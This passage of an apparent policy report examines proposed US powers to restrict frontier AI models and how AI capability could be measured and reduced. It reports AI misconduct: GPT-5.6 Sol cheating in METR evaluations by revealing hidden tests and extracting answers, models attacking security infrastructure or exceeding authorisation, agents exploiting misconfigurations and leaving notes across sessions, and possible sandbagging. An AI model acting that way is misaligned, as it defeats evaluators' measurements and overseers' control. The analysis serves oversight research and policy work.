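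Each order must state the criteria for ending it and describe any corrective action that could remove the danger. The Secretary must lift the order, wholly or partly, once the developer meets those criteria or once lifting it would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer can apply to have the order lifted and must get a decision within 14 days, with written reasons if the Secretary refuses. Partial lifting would allow a gradual return to operation, like the one that PHMSA, the pipeline regulator, required of Keystone. The Secretary must publish final orders and decisions to lift them, with redactions where necessary, so other developers could learn what evidence had been enough, which they could not learn from the June order against Fable 5.

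The FRONTIER Act leaves the content of the criteria to the Secretary. A phrase like "adequate safeguards" might satisfy the drafting requirement but give the developer little guidance. The bill requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the Secretary has already published applicable methods. This gives the department an incentive not to publish any, because it could then restrict a model without a technical assessment.

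Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers any version made by modifying the model's weights, and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. A developer could not avoid a restriction by slightly retraining and renaming the model. But a developer may also need to retrain the model to fix it, and the fixed model would stay restricted until the Secretary approved it, which is in effect a restart approval requirement.

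The short deadlines would put the department under pressure too. Suppose the Secretary had served a provisional order on OpenAI on 20 July and the company had requested a hearing the same day. The decision would have been due by 19 August. If it came on that day, the restriction would have ended on 26 August unless the Secretary had issued a final order. METR and Redwood Research published their report on 26 August, and it covered only part of the attack.

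A long restriction would also be hard to sustain. To restrict a model for 27 months, as long as Keystone ran at reduced pressure, the Secretary would need a provisional order, a final order and about eight renewals, each with a new finding of imminent catastrophe. By the second or third renewal, a developer could argue that a model that has run safely under limits for half a year poses no imminent threat of catastrophe. The duty to lift the order has a better test, based on what would happen without the order, and the renewal clause should probably use the same wording.

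Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent some repeats of the June order, but it might not have prevented the order itself, because the Commerce Department's letter cited a different risk, that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. This limit on federal officials would not bind the states, so California could still create the shutdown power that its Government Operations Agency proposed in November. Disobeying a Section 8 order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and wilful disobedience could bring up to ten years in prison.

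After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked for a committee vote in September and new language on containment, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill. The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties in its three fields, while the revision would override only state laws that are less protective. Politico reported that the revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None of the reported changes concerns emergency orders.

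### The Senate draft

Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (chair of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain advanced models it judges unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account from two aides and two other people. Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and could challenge a block in federal court. In mid-September the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about how far the power should extend and who would run the safety tests.

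A block on release is closer to a licence than to an operating restriction. It would help after a failure only if it also applied to models already in use, and the reported terms do not make clear whether it would. They also include no way for a blocked developer to try again with a safer version.

| Measure | What starts a restriction | What officials could limit | Length | Route back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
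| FTC order or injunction | Unfair or deceptive practice | Specified conduct | Set by the order or the court | Expiry, or a request to change the order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident that has occurred | Answers, access, accounts or the whole system | No limit | None stated, beyond a petition within 48 hours and court review |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Imminent catastrophic risk | All or part of development, release or internal use | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | Written criteria and a duty to lift the order |
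| Senate draft | Government finds a model unsafe | Release | Not reported | Court challenge; nothing else reported |

### Anthropic's proposals and the objections

Anthropic has asked for more government power than any of these measures currently provides. In June, Dario Amodei asked for the government to be able to block models that fail mandatory outside testing. In November, he called for it to be able to block internal training as well as releases, under a defined process. Including training makes sense because the worst known failures of the year involved unreleased models.

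One objection is that large companies favour rules their smaller rivals cannot afford. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by requiring continuous outside assessment only of developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. Its emergency power would apply to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Few small companies can afford to train models at that scale, although the cost is likely to fall.

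Capture can also happen after a law has passed. A regulator that relies on a developer's engineers to explain a failure may come to share their view of it. At Davis-Besse, the NRC let the plant's owner postpone an inspection partly because an earlier shutdown would have been expensive. Independent testers would reduce that dependence if somebody other than the developer chose and paid them. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would hire the verifiers themselves, though only from a list of government-licensed verifiers and subject to rules on conflicts of interest.

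Politicised decisions are a more serious danger, as the Pentagon's unlawful blacklisting of Anthropic showed. The FRONTIER Act gives the final decision to the Commerce Secretary, a member of the President's cabinet, who must consult the department's new under secretary for AI security but can ignore the advice. A defined process with written findings and published criteria would make a pretext easier to expose, but it would not stop a hostile official. Anthropic has told California's governor that courts should be able to block risky AI. This would take the decision away from politicians, but a judge would usually need days to hear the evidence, so an official would still have to make the first, urgent decision.

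Critics also fear that America would lose ground to China. A long restriction on a leading developer would certainly benefit its foreign and domestic rivals, especially if it extended to successor models. But much of the industry's published argument is about the cost of state AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding those laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The figure also does not measure what a 45-day restriction on one model would cost. OpenAI and Anthropic both imposed pauses of several weeks on themselves in 2026, so developers can evidently withstand delays of that length.

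### Constitutional and procedural limits

A developer would first challenge an order for lack of a fair hearing. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take property without due process of law, and restricting a profitable model would almost certainly count as taking property. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about a man who lost his disability benefits, the Supreme Court held that courts must weigh (1) how much the person stands to lose, (2) how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake and how much extra safeguards would help, and (3) the government's interest in acting as it did, including the cost of those safeguards.

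In an AI case, the first two considerations may favour the developer. It could lose tens of millions of dollars a day, and officials acting within hours on incomplete technical evidence will sometimes be wrong. If the danger is real, the government has a very strong interest in acting before a hearing, because waiting for one could allow the harm to occur.

Courts have usually let the government act at once but required a prompt hearing afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately. The mine's owner could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. Two years earlier, in *Barry v. Barchi*, the court had accepted the immediate suspension of a racehorse trainer but found a due process violation because the law did not assure him a prompt hearing. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), it accepted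 a wait of up to 90 days for a suspended bank official, partly because a grand jury had already found grounds to charge him with a crime.

The FRONTIER Act's hearing looks adequate by these standards. The developer can see the information the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. But until there is a final order, a court can hear only constitutional claims, so a developer could spend up to 45 days under an order based on a misreading of the statute. The Kill Switch Act gives faster access to a court, but within the department the developer can only request reconsideration, and the department need not answer. A court might save that procedure by requiring the department to hold a real hearing soon after the order.

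The second limit is ordinary judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, which largely did not apply to the June export order. Courts can set aside a decision as arbitrary or capricious, which in practice means that the agency ignored relevant evidence or failed to give a sensible explanation. The FRONTIER Act adopts this test for final orders, and the test would apply by default to decisions under the Kill Switch Act. Judges tend to defer to agencies on scientific predictions, but in 2024 the Supreme Court told them to decide for themselves what a statute means. The Commerce Secretary would therefore get some deference on whether a model can write a working cyberweapon, and much less on whether "imminent" includes a danger six months away.

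The test would also apply when a regulator refuses to lift a restriction. An agency that had published a pass mark would have difficulty rejecting a model that met it. Without one, the developer would have to show that the refusal was unreasonable, which is a much harder case to win.

Section 558(c) of title 5 of the U.S. Code also requires an agency to give the holder of a federal licence written notice of the problem and a chance to comply before starting proceedings to suspend or withdraw the licence. This requirement does not apply if the holder acted wilfully or if public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. AI developers need no licence to run a model, so the rule gives them little protection at present. It could become relevant after a conditional restart, because the statute defines a licence broadly enough to include many kinds of official permission. A developer allowed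 to run its model under conditions could then claim a right to notice and a chance to comply before a second suspension, although the safety exception would often defeat that claim.

The First Amendment argument is less settled. Developers can argue that a model's answers are speech, that users have a right to receive them, and that an order stopping them in advance is a prior restraint, which courts almost never allow. Appeals courts have treated computer code as speech in some cases. But in 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The same year, the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the law affected speech but found that the government was concerned with data collection, not with what people said.

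The outcome would therefore probably depend on what the regulator limited and why. A ban on giving agents internet access during training restricts conduct, so a court would likely uphold it. An order that stopped a chatbot from discussing a subject would be much harder to defend. A shutdown of an entire model falls between the two, because it blocks a lot of harmless speech to prevent a small amount of dangerous conduct. A developer would argue that a narrower limit was available, so the government would have a stronger case if it could show that narrower limits had already failed.

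### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of the bills had become law by early December. The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu, who was elected House Democratic caucus chair on 18 November, wanted to pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan had not released the full text of her revision by 29 November. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, and Politico reported that she might continue without him. The Senate negotiators are not known to have published a draft.

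Any bill that fails to pass by 3 January lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Their House majority is enough to pass a bill there, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a forecast by the law firm Crowell & Moring, identifies openings for bipartisan bills but calls their scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

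A power to restrict models has support in both parties. Lau and colleagues report that Moran, the Republican co-sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, will help lead a new House caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen members. A business group, the Leadership Now Project, has called for the government to have authority to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. Lieu is also drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure, so the next Congress may start with several competing bills. Only the July version of the FRONTIER Act is known to specify how a restriction on a model could be lifted.

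## Whether AI capability can be measured well enough to set a limit

No single measure of a frontier model's general capability is yet reliable enough for a regulator to put in an order and enforce. In June 2026, one organisation scored the same AI test runs in three ways and got results that differed by a factor of more than 20. Tests of a specific dangerous ability, such as breaking into a computer network, are much closer to being usable.

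### Training compute, benchmark scores and the Epoch index

Lawmakers have mostly relied on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, and the FRONTIER Act's is 10^26. Engineers estimate training compute for an ordinary language model by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

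Training compute is a sensible basis for deciding which models a law covers, because the developer knows the figure early and an auditor can check it against computing records. It works poorly as a limit on a model that has already failed, because a finished model's training compute never falls and the developer could comply only by switching to another model. Developers also keep getting more performance from the same compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model trained just under a fixed limit would perform as well as one trained two years earlier with eight times the compute.

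An order could instead name a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers. Scores are easy to obtain and repeat, but differences between them are hard to interpret. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no interval scale, on which each extra unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same rise in temperature. A rise from 40 to 50 per cent on a benchmark might take a small advance or a large one. If he is right, an order modelled on Keystone's 80 per cent limit makes no sense, because nobody can say what 80 per cent of a model's capability is. An order to score no higher than a named older model would be more workable, since a ranking doesn't need equal units.

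The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain that it uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions together. Epoch gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. It then chooses the values that best fit the known results under this formula:

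expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

On Epoch's scale, a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on that benchmark. The method can compare models that never took the same tests. Its units are arbitrary, however. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and an official can't tell from a score of 150 what a model can do. Epoch also estimates all the values together, so a new benchmark can change an old model's score, and a developer could exceed a limit without having changed anything.

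A high rank on the index is also a poor guide to whether a model can do a given job. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tried six models on its own staff's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon measures a model's capability by how long a skilled person would need to do the same work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent horizon as the task length at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can score them.

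METR first pays professionals to do the tasks against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. Nguyen and Fithian count 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts each. For 29 per cent of the tasks METR had no valid human times, for example because too few people succeeded, and it used an expert's figure instead. It then runs the AI six times on each task and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

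ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, α is higher for more capable models, and β is the rate at which success falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50 per cent horizon is 2^(α/β).

If β is 0.7 and the horizon is 12 hours, a 48-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the right side is −1.4 and the chance of success is about 20 per cent. A model that complied with a 12-hour cap would therefore still complete some tasks that take a person more than a working week. Ten independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to 89 per cent, but in practice attempts are not independent. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so retrying helps only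 with some tasks.

An order would also have to specify a success rate. With the same β, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours has an 80 per cent horizon of only about three hours. Both figures refer to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A rule that a person must approve each further hour of an agent's work would instead limit the agent's running time, which an inspector could check with a clock.

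Equal proportional increases in the horizon can also require different gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A limit of 10 minutes would be almost useless, because a slight error in the test could change the measured horizon several-fold. The fitted curve is close to a straight line for longer tasks, so this is less of a problem for a limit of 12 hours.

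### An order that caps a model at 12 hours

Suppose a regulator had ordered OpenAI in June 2026 to keep GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 per cent time horizon at or below 12 hours. METR (2026) tested the model that month, before its general release, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests used for scoring. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time-horizon estimate depended on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

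| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Against a 12-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Under by 42 minutes, but the interval includes the limit |
| Run discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Over |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Not published | Over by a factor of more than 22 |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a scale that shows 130 pounds for a barefoot person and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals. That judgment is useful expert advice, but OpenAI could easily have contested it as the basis for a fine.

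METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, makes sense for measuring how well a model does honest work. A regulator worried about hacking might object that exploiting a flaw to reach hidden files is a small instance of the danger. If the rule were used to set a legal limit, it would also make compliance easier for a model that cheated more than an equally able one, because its time horizon would be shorter. Counting every cheat as a success is no better, because a model that steals the answer to a 100-hour task has not shown it could do the work. An order should probably treat cheating as a separate breach with its own limit.

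Even if everyone accepted the standard rule, the interval of 5 to 40 hours would not decide the case. Whichever side had the burden of proof would fail, because OpenAI could not prove compliance with the upper end above 12 hours, and the regulator could not prove a breach with the lower end below 12. If the interval kept the same proportions, the estimate would have to fall to about 3.4 hours to prove compliance, or rise to about 27 hours to prove a breach. Going from the lower figure to the higher takes three doublings. METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so the test would be inconclusive over about a year of progress.

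The human times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If the same correction applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, its horizon would rise from 11.3 hours to between 14.5 and 16.6 hours, which is over the limit. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

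The same reanalysis also suggests a better design for the order. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the horizons themselves. A regulator could measure the horizon of the model in use at the time of the failure and cap the restricted version at, say, half of it on the same tasks, much as PHMSA based Keystone's limit on the pressure when the weld broke. An error that affects both measurements equally would cancel out, but errors from cheating would not if the restricted version cheated more or less than the original.

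The order would also have to name a version of the test. In January, METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The estimates changed, though mostly within the old intervals. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its results. Revisions like these are normal in research, but they could put a previously compliant model over a limit of exactly 12 hours.

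### The harness and the tester's effort

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments that a model has to explore to work out what to do. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported on 3 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's neutral Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the second harness as proprietary software that rival developers can't use. If an order had capped the score at 80 per cent, the same model would have met the limit with the first harness and exceeded it with the second.

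The neutral harness is fairer for comparing companies. A safety regulator should care more about the higher score, at least if customers can use similar software, because it shows what the system can do for a skilled user. Even that score may not be an upper bound, since someone could later write a better harness.

A model's performance also depends heavily on whether it can write out its reasoning before answering. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that, without this step, GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about three minutes. The paper's 43 benchmarks differ from METR's tasks, so the figure isn't directly comparable with horizons of many hours. The result still suggests that a tester could make a capable model look weak by changing one setting.

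To bring out a model's best performance, METR tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks, picks a suitable harness, fixes failures unrelated to ability, and checks afterwards that the model had a large enough token budget. A tester who skips these steps will probably underestimate the model's capability. Under a capability limit, the developer would benefit from an underestimate, so a regulator could not safely rely on the developer's own tests.

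A model might also underperform deliberately. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a review of GPT-5 in which METR used AI to read the model's reasoning and concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. METR's confidence rested partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist, which a regulator would want the power to verify.

A model's capability score can go out of date even if the model is not trained further. In March 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published results from tests in which models tried to attack simulated computer networks, known as cyber ranges. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt improved performance by up to 59 per cent and required no special skill from the operator. A model could therefore stay within a limit at one budget and exceed it as soon as a customer paid for a larger one. An order would need to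 either cap the budget or require a new test whenever the budget, tools or training changed.

### Long tasks, and work that software cannot score

After a failure, a regulator will often be dealing with one of the most capable models, which are the hardest to measure. METR warns that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because few of its present tasks are long enough. In late 2025, METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes, so the upper bound was less than five times the lower bound. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the upper bound was eight times the lower bound, even under the most favourable rule.

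Benchmarks with a maximum score have a similar problem. Once models score 99.9 per cent, a slightly better model and a vastly better one get nearly the same score. Regulators can still use a saturated test to enforce a low limit, since a score of 40 per cent is as easy to interpret as before, but they can't use it to keep a model slightly below the frontier.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive because each takes skilled people days of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026, reports a new set of measurements. According to Newsroom America, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI tests, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Such tasks are closer to real research,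 but they depend on human judgement, which a company could dispute more easily than an automatic score.

Automatic scoring can also accept work that an expert would reject. A note listed in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found that many code changes that pass the SWE-bench benchmark would not be merged into the software they were written for. This error makes a model look more capable than it is, so it doesn't endanger the public, but it may subject the developer to a restriction it doesn't deserve.

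Evidence from inside the companies suggests that AI can reliably complete only much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks imply. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons he derives from the Epoch index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, so the gap was wider before the adjustment. A single horizon also doesn't show how much success varies between types of task. OpenAI reported in November that its agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35 per cent in launching them and 25 per cent in writing code for running finished models.

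A regulator should not find these figures too reassuring. Research work is messy, and success may take weeks to confirm. An attacker who breaks into a server knows at once that the attack has worked, so hacking resembles a benchmark task more than most office work does. A model that needs constant help from researchers in a laboratory might still be very good at breaking into a hospital's network.

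### Capability and propensity

A capability test measures whether a system can do something harmful, while propensity is how often it does so without being asked. Several failures in 2026 were problems of propensity, as when OpenAI's long-running model and GPT-6.1 Astra went beyond what they were authorised to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found it extremely able at hard problems but prone to going beyond what the user wanted. That is one commentator's impression, but a system can evidently be very capable and still behave badly.

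A lower capability score does not necessarily mean a lower risk. Suppose that a model tries to break out of its sandbox in one task out of 10,000 and succeeds in 80 per cent of its attempts, which gives eight escapes per 100,000 tasks. If a less capable replacement succeeds in only 40 per cent of its attempts but tries in one task out of 1,000, it will escape 40 times per 100,000 tasks, five times as often.

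A weaker model could plausibly attempt misconduct more often, because unsolved tasks led to much of the misconduct in the Hugging Face attack. If a developer reduced a model's ability but gave it the same work, more of that work would be too hard for it, and it might look for shortcuts more often. Nobody is known to have tested this. A developer could reduce the danger by assigning easier tasks.

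Capability still matters, because it limits the worst outcome. An agent that cannot find an unknown software flaw cannot use one to enter another company's servers, however often it tries. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR called capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models, though it expects alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) to matter more as capabilities grow. A capability limit is therefore best suited to failures where someone used the system to do harm, or where one success would be catastrophic. If the failure happened because the system exceeded its instructions, the order should also limit how often the system does so.

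A model's propensity to cause harm is harder to measure than its ability to do so. One successful attack proves that a model can attack, but a thousand harmless runs do not rule out that it attacks once in every 10,000. In its February 2026 progress report, METR described its work on testing what AI systems are likely to do as exploratory. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars met emissions limits only under test conditions.

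### A fixed test for one named hazard

Regulators usually set limits before they have a complete theory of what they are measuring. Police can enforce an alcohol limit for drivers because everyone uses the same kind of test, even though the limit does not capture everything about fitness to drive. An AI regulator could similarly test whether a model can do one dangerous thing under fixed conditions, rather than measure its general capability. Developers already assess models in roughly this way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates Sol and the two smaller models in its family High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but below High in AI self-improvement.

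To be repeatable, such a test would have to settle in advance the matters that made the other measures unreliable:

- the tasks, which the testers keep secret, and the version of the model;
- the harness, the tools and the number of tokens for each attempt;
- whether the safeguards are on or off;
- the number of attempts, and what counts as success or cheating;
- the result that breaches the limit, and which side has to prove it.

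The UK's cyber ranges show that measuring capability well enough to set a limit is feasible. One range simulates a company's network, and a model needs 32 steps to take it over completely. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that an early Mythos model had completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. A regulator could require that a restricted system not complete the range within a given budget. The result would be much easier to interpret than a time horizon, because the attacker either controls the network or does not. The regulator would still need to work out statistically how many failed attempts are enough, as with any test of a repair.

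A fixed test works best when success is unmistakable and the model's result is far from the limit. It also works well for comparing a model before and after a change, if the test is hard enough. The problems Anthropic used to compare Fable 5 with weaker models were not hard enough.

The approach is much less convincing for biological weapons. Testers can't let a model help make one to see whether it works, so they use exam questions or harmless laboratory tasks, and it is uncertain how well the results reflect the real danger. The approach is weaker still for speeding up AI research, where people disagree about what success would look like. Even for hacking, repeatable results don't necessarily show what a model could do in a real attack. The UK's simulated network had no staff trying to stop the attack, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-defended company. Failing the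 test doesn't rule out danger either, because the model might succeed against a different kind of network or with a harness that appears after the test.

A developer that knows the test can train its model to fail it while keeping most of its other abilities. To prevent this, the regulator would need a large set of secret tasks and would have to replace them regularly. Replacing the tasks makes results from different years harder to compare, but an order that lasts a few months might need only one set.

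Government standards for testing AI capability are at an early stage. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published draft guidance on running automated benchmarks. The draft recommends good practice but sets no pass marks. The FRONTIER Act would leave the Commerce Secretary to choose the methods.

Outside testers currently have little of the authority that enforcement would need. METR (2026) had ten business days of access for its work on Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks. It stated that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold. For its GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR said that OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information, although METR changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review. Such access still depends on company policy, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should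 they be?* (2026).

For a larger study in November, METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. That may be a good reason, but if the measurements behind a regulator's decisions stayed secret, a company under a restriction could not challenge a rival's better treatment, and the public could not judge a restart. A regulator would at least need to see all the evidence itself and publish its method and result.

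METR says that measuring a time horizon usually takes at least one to two weeks, even though the runs could in theory finish in a day. An official who has to act within hours of a serious failure can't wait that long, so the first order would have to limit something an inspector can check at once, such as internet access. A capability test would become useful later, when the developer applied to have that limit relaxed.

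## How capability can be lowered, and what evidence should restore it

A regulator can order a developer to make a system less capable without measuring its capability exactly. The developer can disconnect the system from the internet, bring back an older model or reduce the computing power used for each task, and an inspector can check most of these changes. Lifting the order takes more evidence, because the developer has to show that a dangerous event has become rare, and that takes a great many tests.

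### Ways to reduce a system

| Measure | What it reduces | Useful work lost | Whether an outsider can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier model | Abilities gained since that model | Some of almost everything | Yes, with a reference copy of the weights |
| Block a subject with classifiers | Answers on that subject | Legitimate work close to it | Partly, by sending test requests |
| Remove tools or internet access | Direct action on outside systems | Web research, installing software, much agent work | Yes, by inspecting the network and trying to get out |
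| Shorten unsupervised work | Time in which a mistake can grow unnoticed | Long projects | Yes, if the logs are complete |
| Cap computing per task | Success on hard tasks | Difficult mathematics, long debugging | Yes, from usage records, unless users split tasks |
| Limit the number of copies | Total exposure and the speed of damage | Volume; some customers must wait | Yes, by counting chips and sessions |
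| Remove knowledge by further training | Ability in one subject | Neighbouring knowledge | Poorly, because the knowledge may only be hidden |

Returning to an earlier model is the quickest way to reduce capability broadly, since the developer usually still has the old weights and knows how the model behaves. It helps only if the older model lacks the dangerous ability and misbehaves no more often than the new one. Either condition can fail. Weaker models found the same vulnerabilities as the jailbroken Fable 5. In OpenAI's test without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked the surrounding security infrastructure, while the newer Astra never did. Ordering OpenAI to return from Astra to Sol could therefore have reduced capability but increased misbehavior. A regulator should test the older model before ordering a developer to use it.

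Classifiers are the narrowest option. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) tested classifiers that block dangerous requests to a Claude model, mainly about chemical weapons. Across 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, the success rate fell from 86 to 4.4 per cent. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and computing by 23.7 per cent. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that a later version wrongly refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary requests and added about 1 per cent to computing. Few people have an innocent need for detailed help with nerve agents, so a classifier can block that subject while refusing few legitimate requests. Hacking is harder to block, because a request that helps an attacker find a flaw often also helps the owner fix it. The repaired Fable 5 classifier interrupted harmless coding more often for this reason.

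Without tools or internet access, a system can do much less to anyone outside the laboratory, although a person can still carry its advice to another computer. The developer can restore some of the system's usefulness with an allowlist, which lets it reach only approved addresses. US government guidance of October 2026 recommends strict allowlists that run through a monitored gateway, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The guidance also advises developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". OpenAI's agents did so in the break-out exercise before the company's October restart, so a developer can't rely on switching off browsing in a settings menu.

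A limit on unsupervised work gives people a chance to catch a mistake before it grows, but the supervision takes a lot of labour. If 1,000 agents each need approval every hour and a reviewer spends five minutes on each, the company needs about 83 reviewers working at all times. Reviewers would probably start approving requests without reading them. The limit also fails if an agent can leave instructions for its next session. OpenAI's agents left notes for one another on a shared server in May 2026, and an hourly reset would not have deleted them.

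The effect of a computing cap depends on the task. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7 per cent on its first puzzle benchmark at a modest budget and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. Cutting the larger budget by more than 99 per cent would therefore have lowered the score by only about 12 points. In the UK's tests on simulated networks, however, a larger token budget made a big difference. A cap therefore seems more useful against long, multi-step attacks than against a dangerous answer that the model can give at once. Developers could try a cap with little extra effort, because they already meter computing for billing.

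A limit on copies gives the system fewer chances to fail, as the fleet limit on Cruise did, and slows any damage that grows with the number of agents. The order has to define what counts as a copy, because a model loaded on one server usually handles many conversations at once. A cap of 1,000 loaded models might permit tens of thousands of sessions.

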